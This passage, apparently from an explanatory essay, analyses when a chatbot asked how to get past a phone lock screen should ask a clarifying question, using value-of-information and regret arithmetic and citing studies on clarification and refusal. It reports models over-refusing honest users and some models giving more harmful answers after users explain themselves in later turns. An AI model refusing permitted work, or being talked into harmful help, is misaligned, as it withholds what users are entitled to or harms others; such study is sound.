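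If asking costs 1 point and the user always tells the truth, the chatbot can then answer the child and refuse the thief. Asking is therefore worth

*10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p*,

which beats the other three responses whenever *p* is between 10% and 90%. It also cuts the largest regret from 4 to 1. The worst-case rule still refuses, because asking a thief loses a point.

Thieves may lie. If a third of the people making the request are thieves, the question is worth asking only if fewer than 70% of the thieves claim to be the owner's child. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has the assistant predict replies with an internal model of the user, and stresses that this model must be reasonably realistic.

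Under OpenAI's published guidance, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, a model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. It should usually attempt an answer, but be more careful when a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with a financial transaction. Models seldom ask, however. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that Claude models asked most often, but for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Evaluations may discourage asking because, according to Gupta and Tanwisuth, they often score a clarifying question as a refusal.

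Clarification helps honest users. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which the first request looked harmful but the user had a harmless purpose. The 14 models' first responses supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the information these users needed. After users explained themselves in later messages, the range rose to between 37.0% and 75.2%.

The loss of safety varied by model. On a five-point scale, where 4 or more counts as harmful, the average of each conversation's highest harm score rose from 1.5 to 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.5 to 3.9 for Qwen3-Next 80B. Starting with a firm refusal gave no lasting safety advantage. Every simulated user was honest, so the experiment doesn't show how well these models would handle users who lie to get help with something harmful.

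Users also can't say what the developer wants. The child can explain whose phone it is, but only the developer can say whether a chatbot should explain how to get past a lock screen at all. Regan and Boutilier use regret to choose questions about what the developer wants. For the phone request, a system using their method might ask the developer whether a full answer is worth at least 8 points if the request is harmless. A "no" would cut the largest regret of partly helping from 4 to 2, while a "yes" would leave it at 4.
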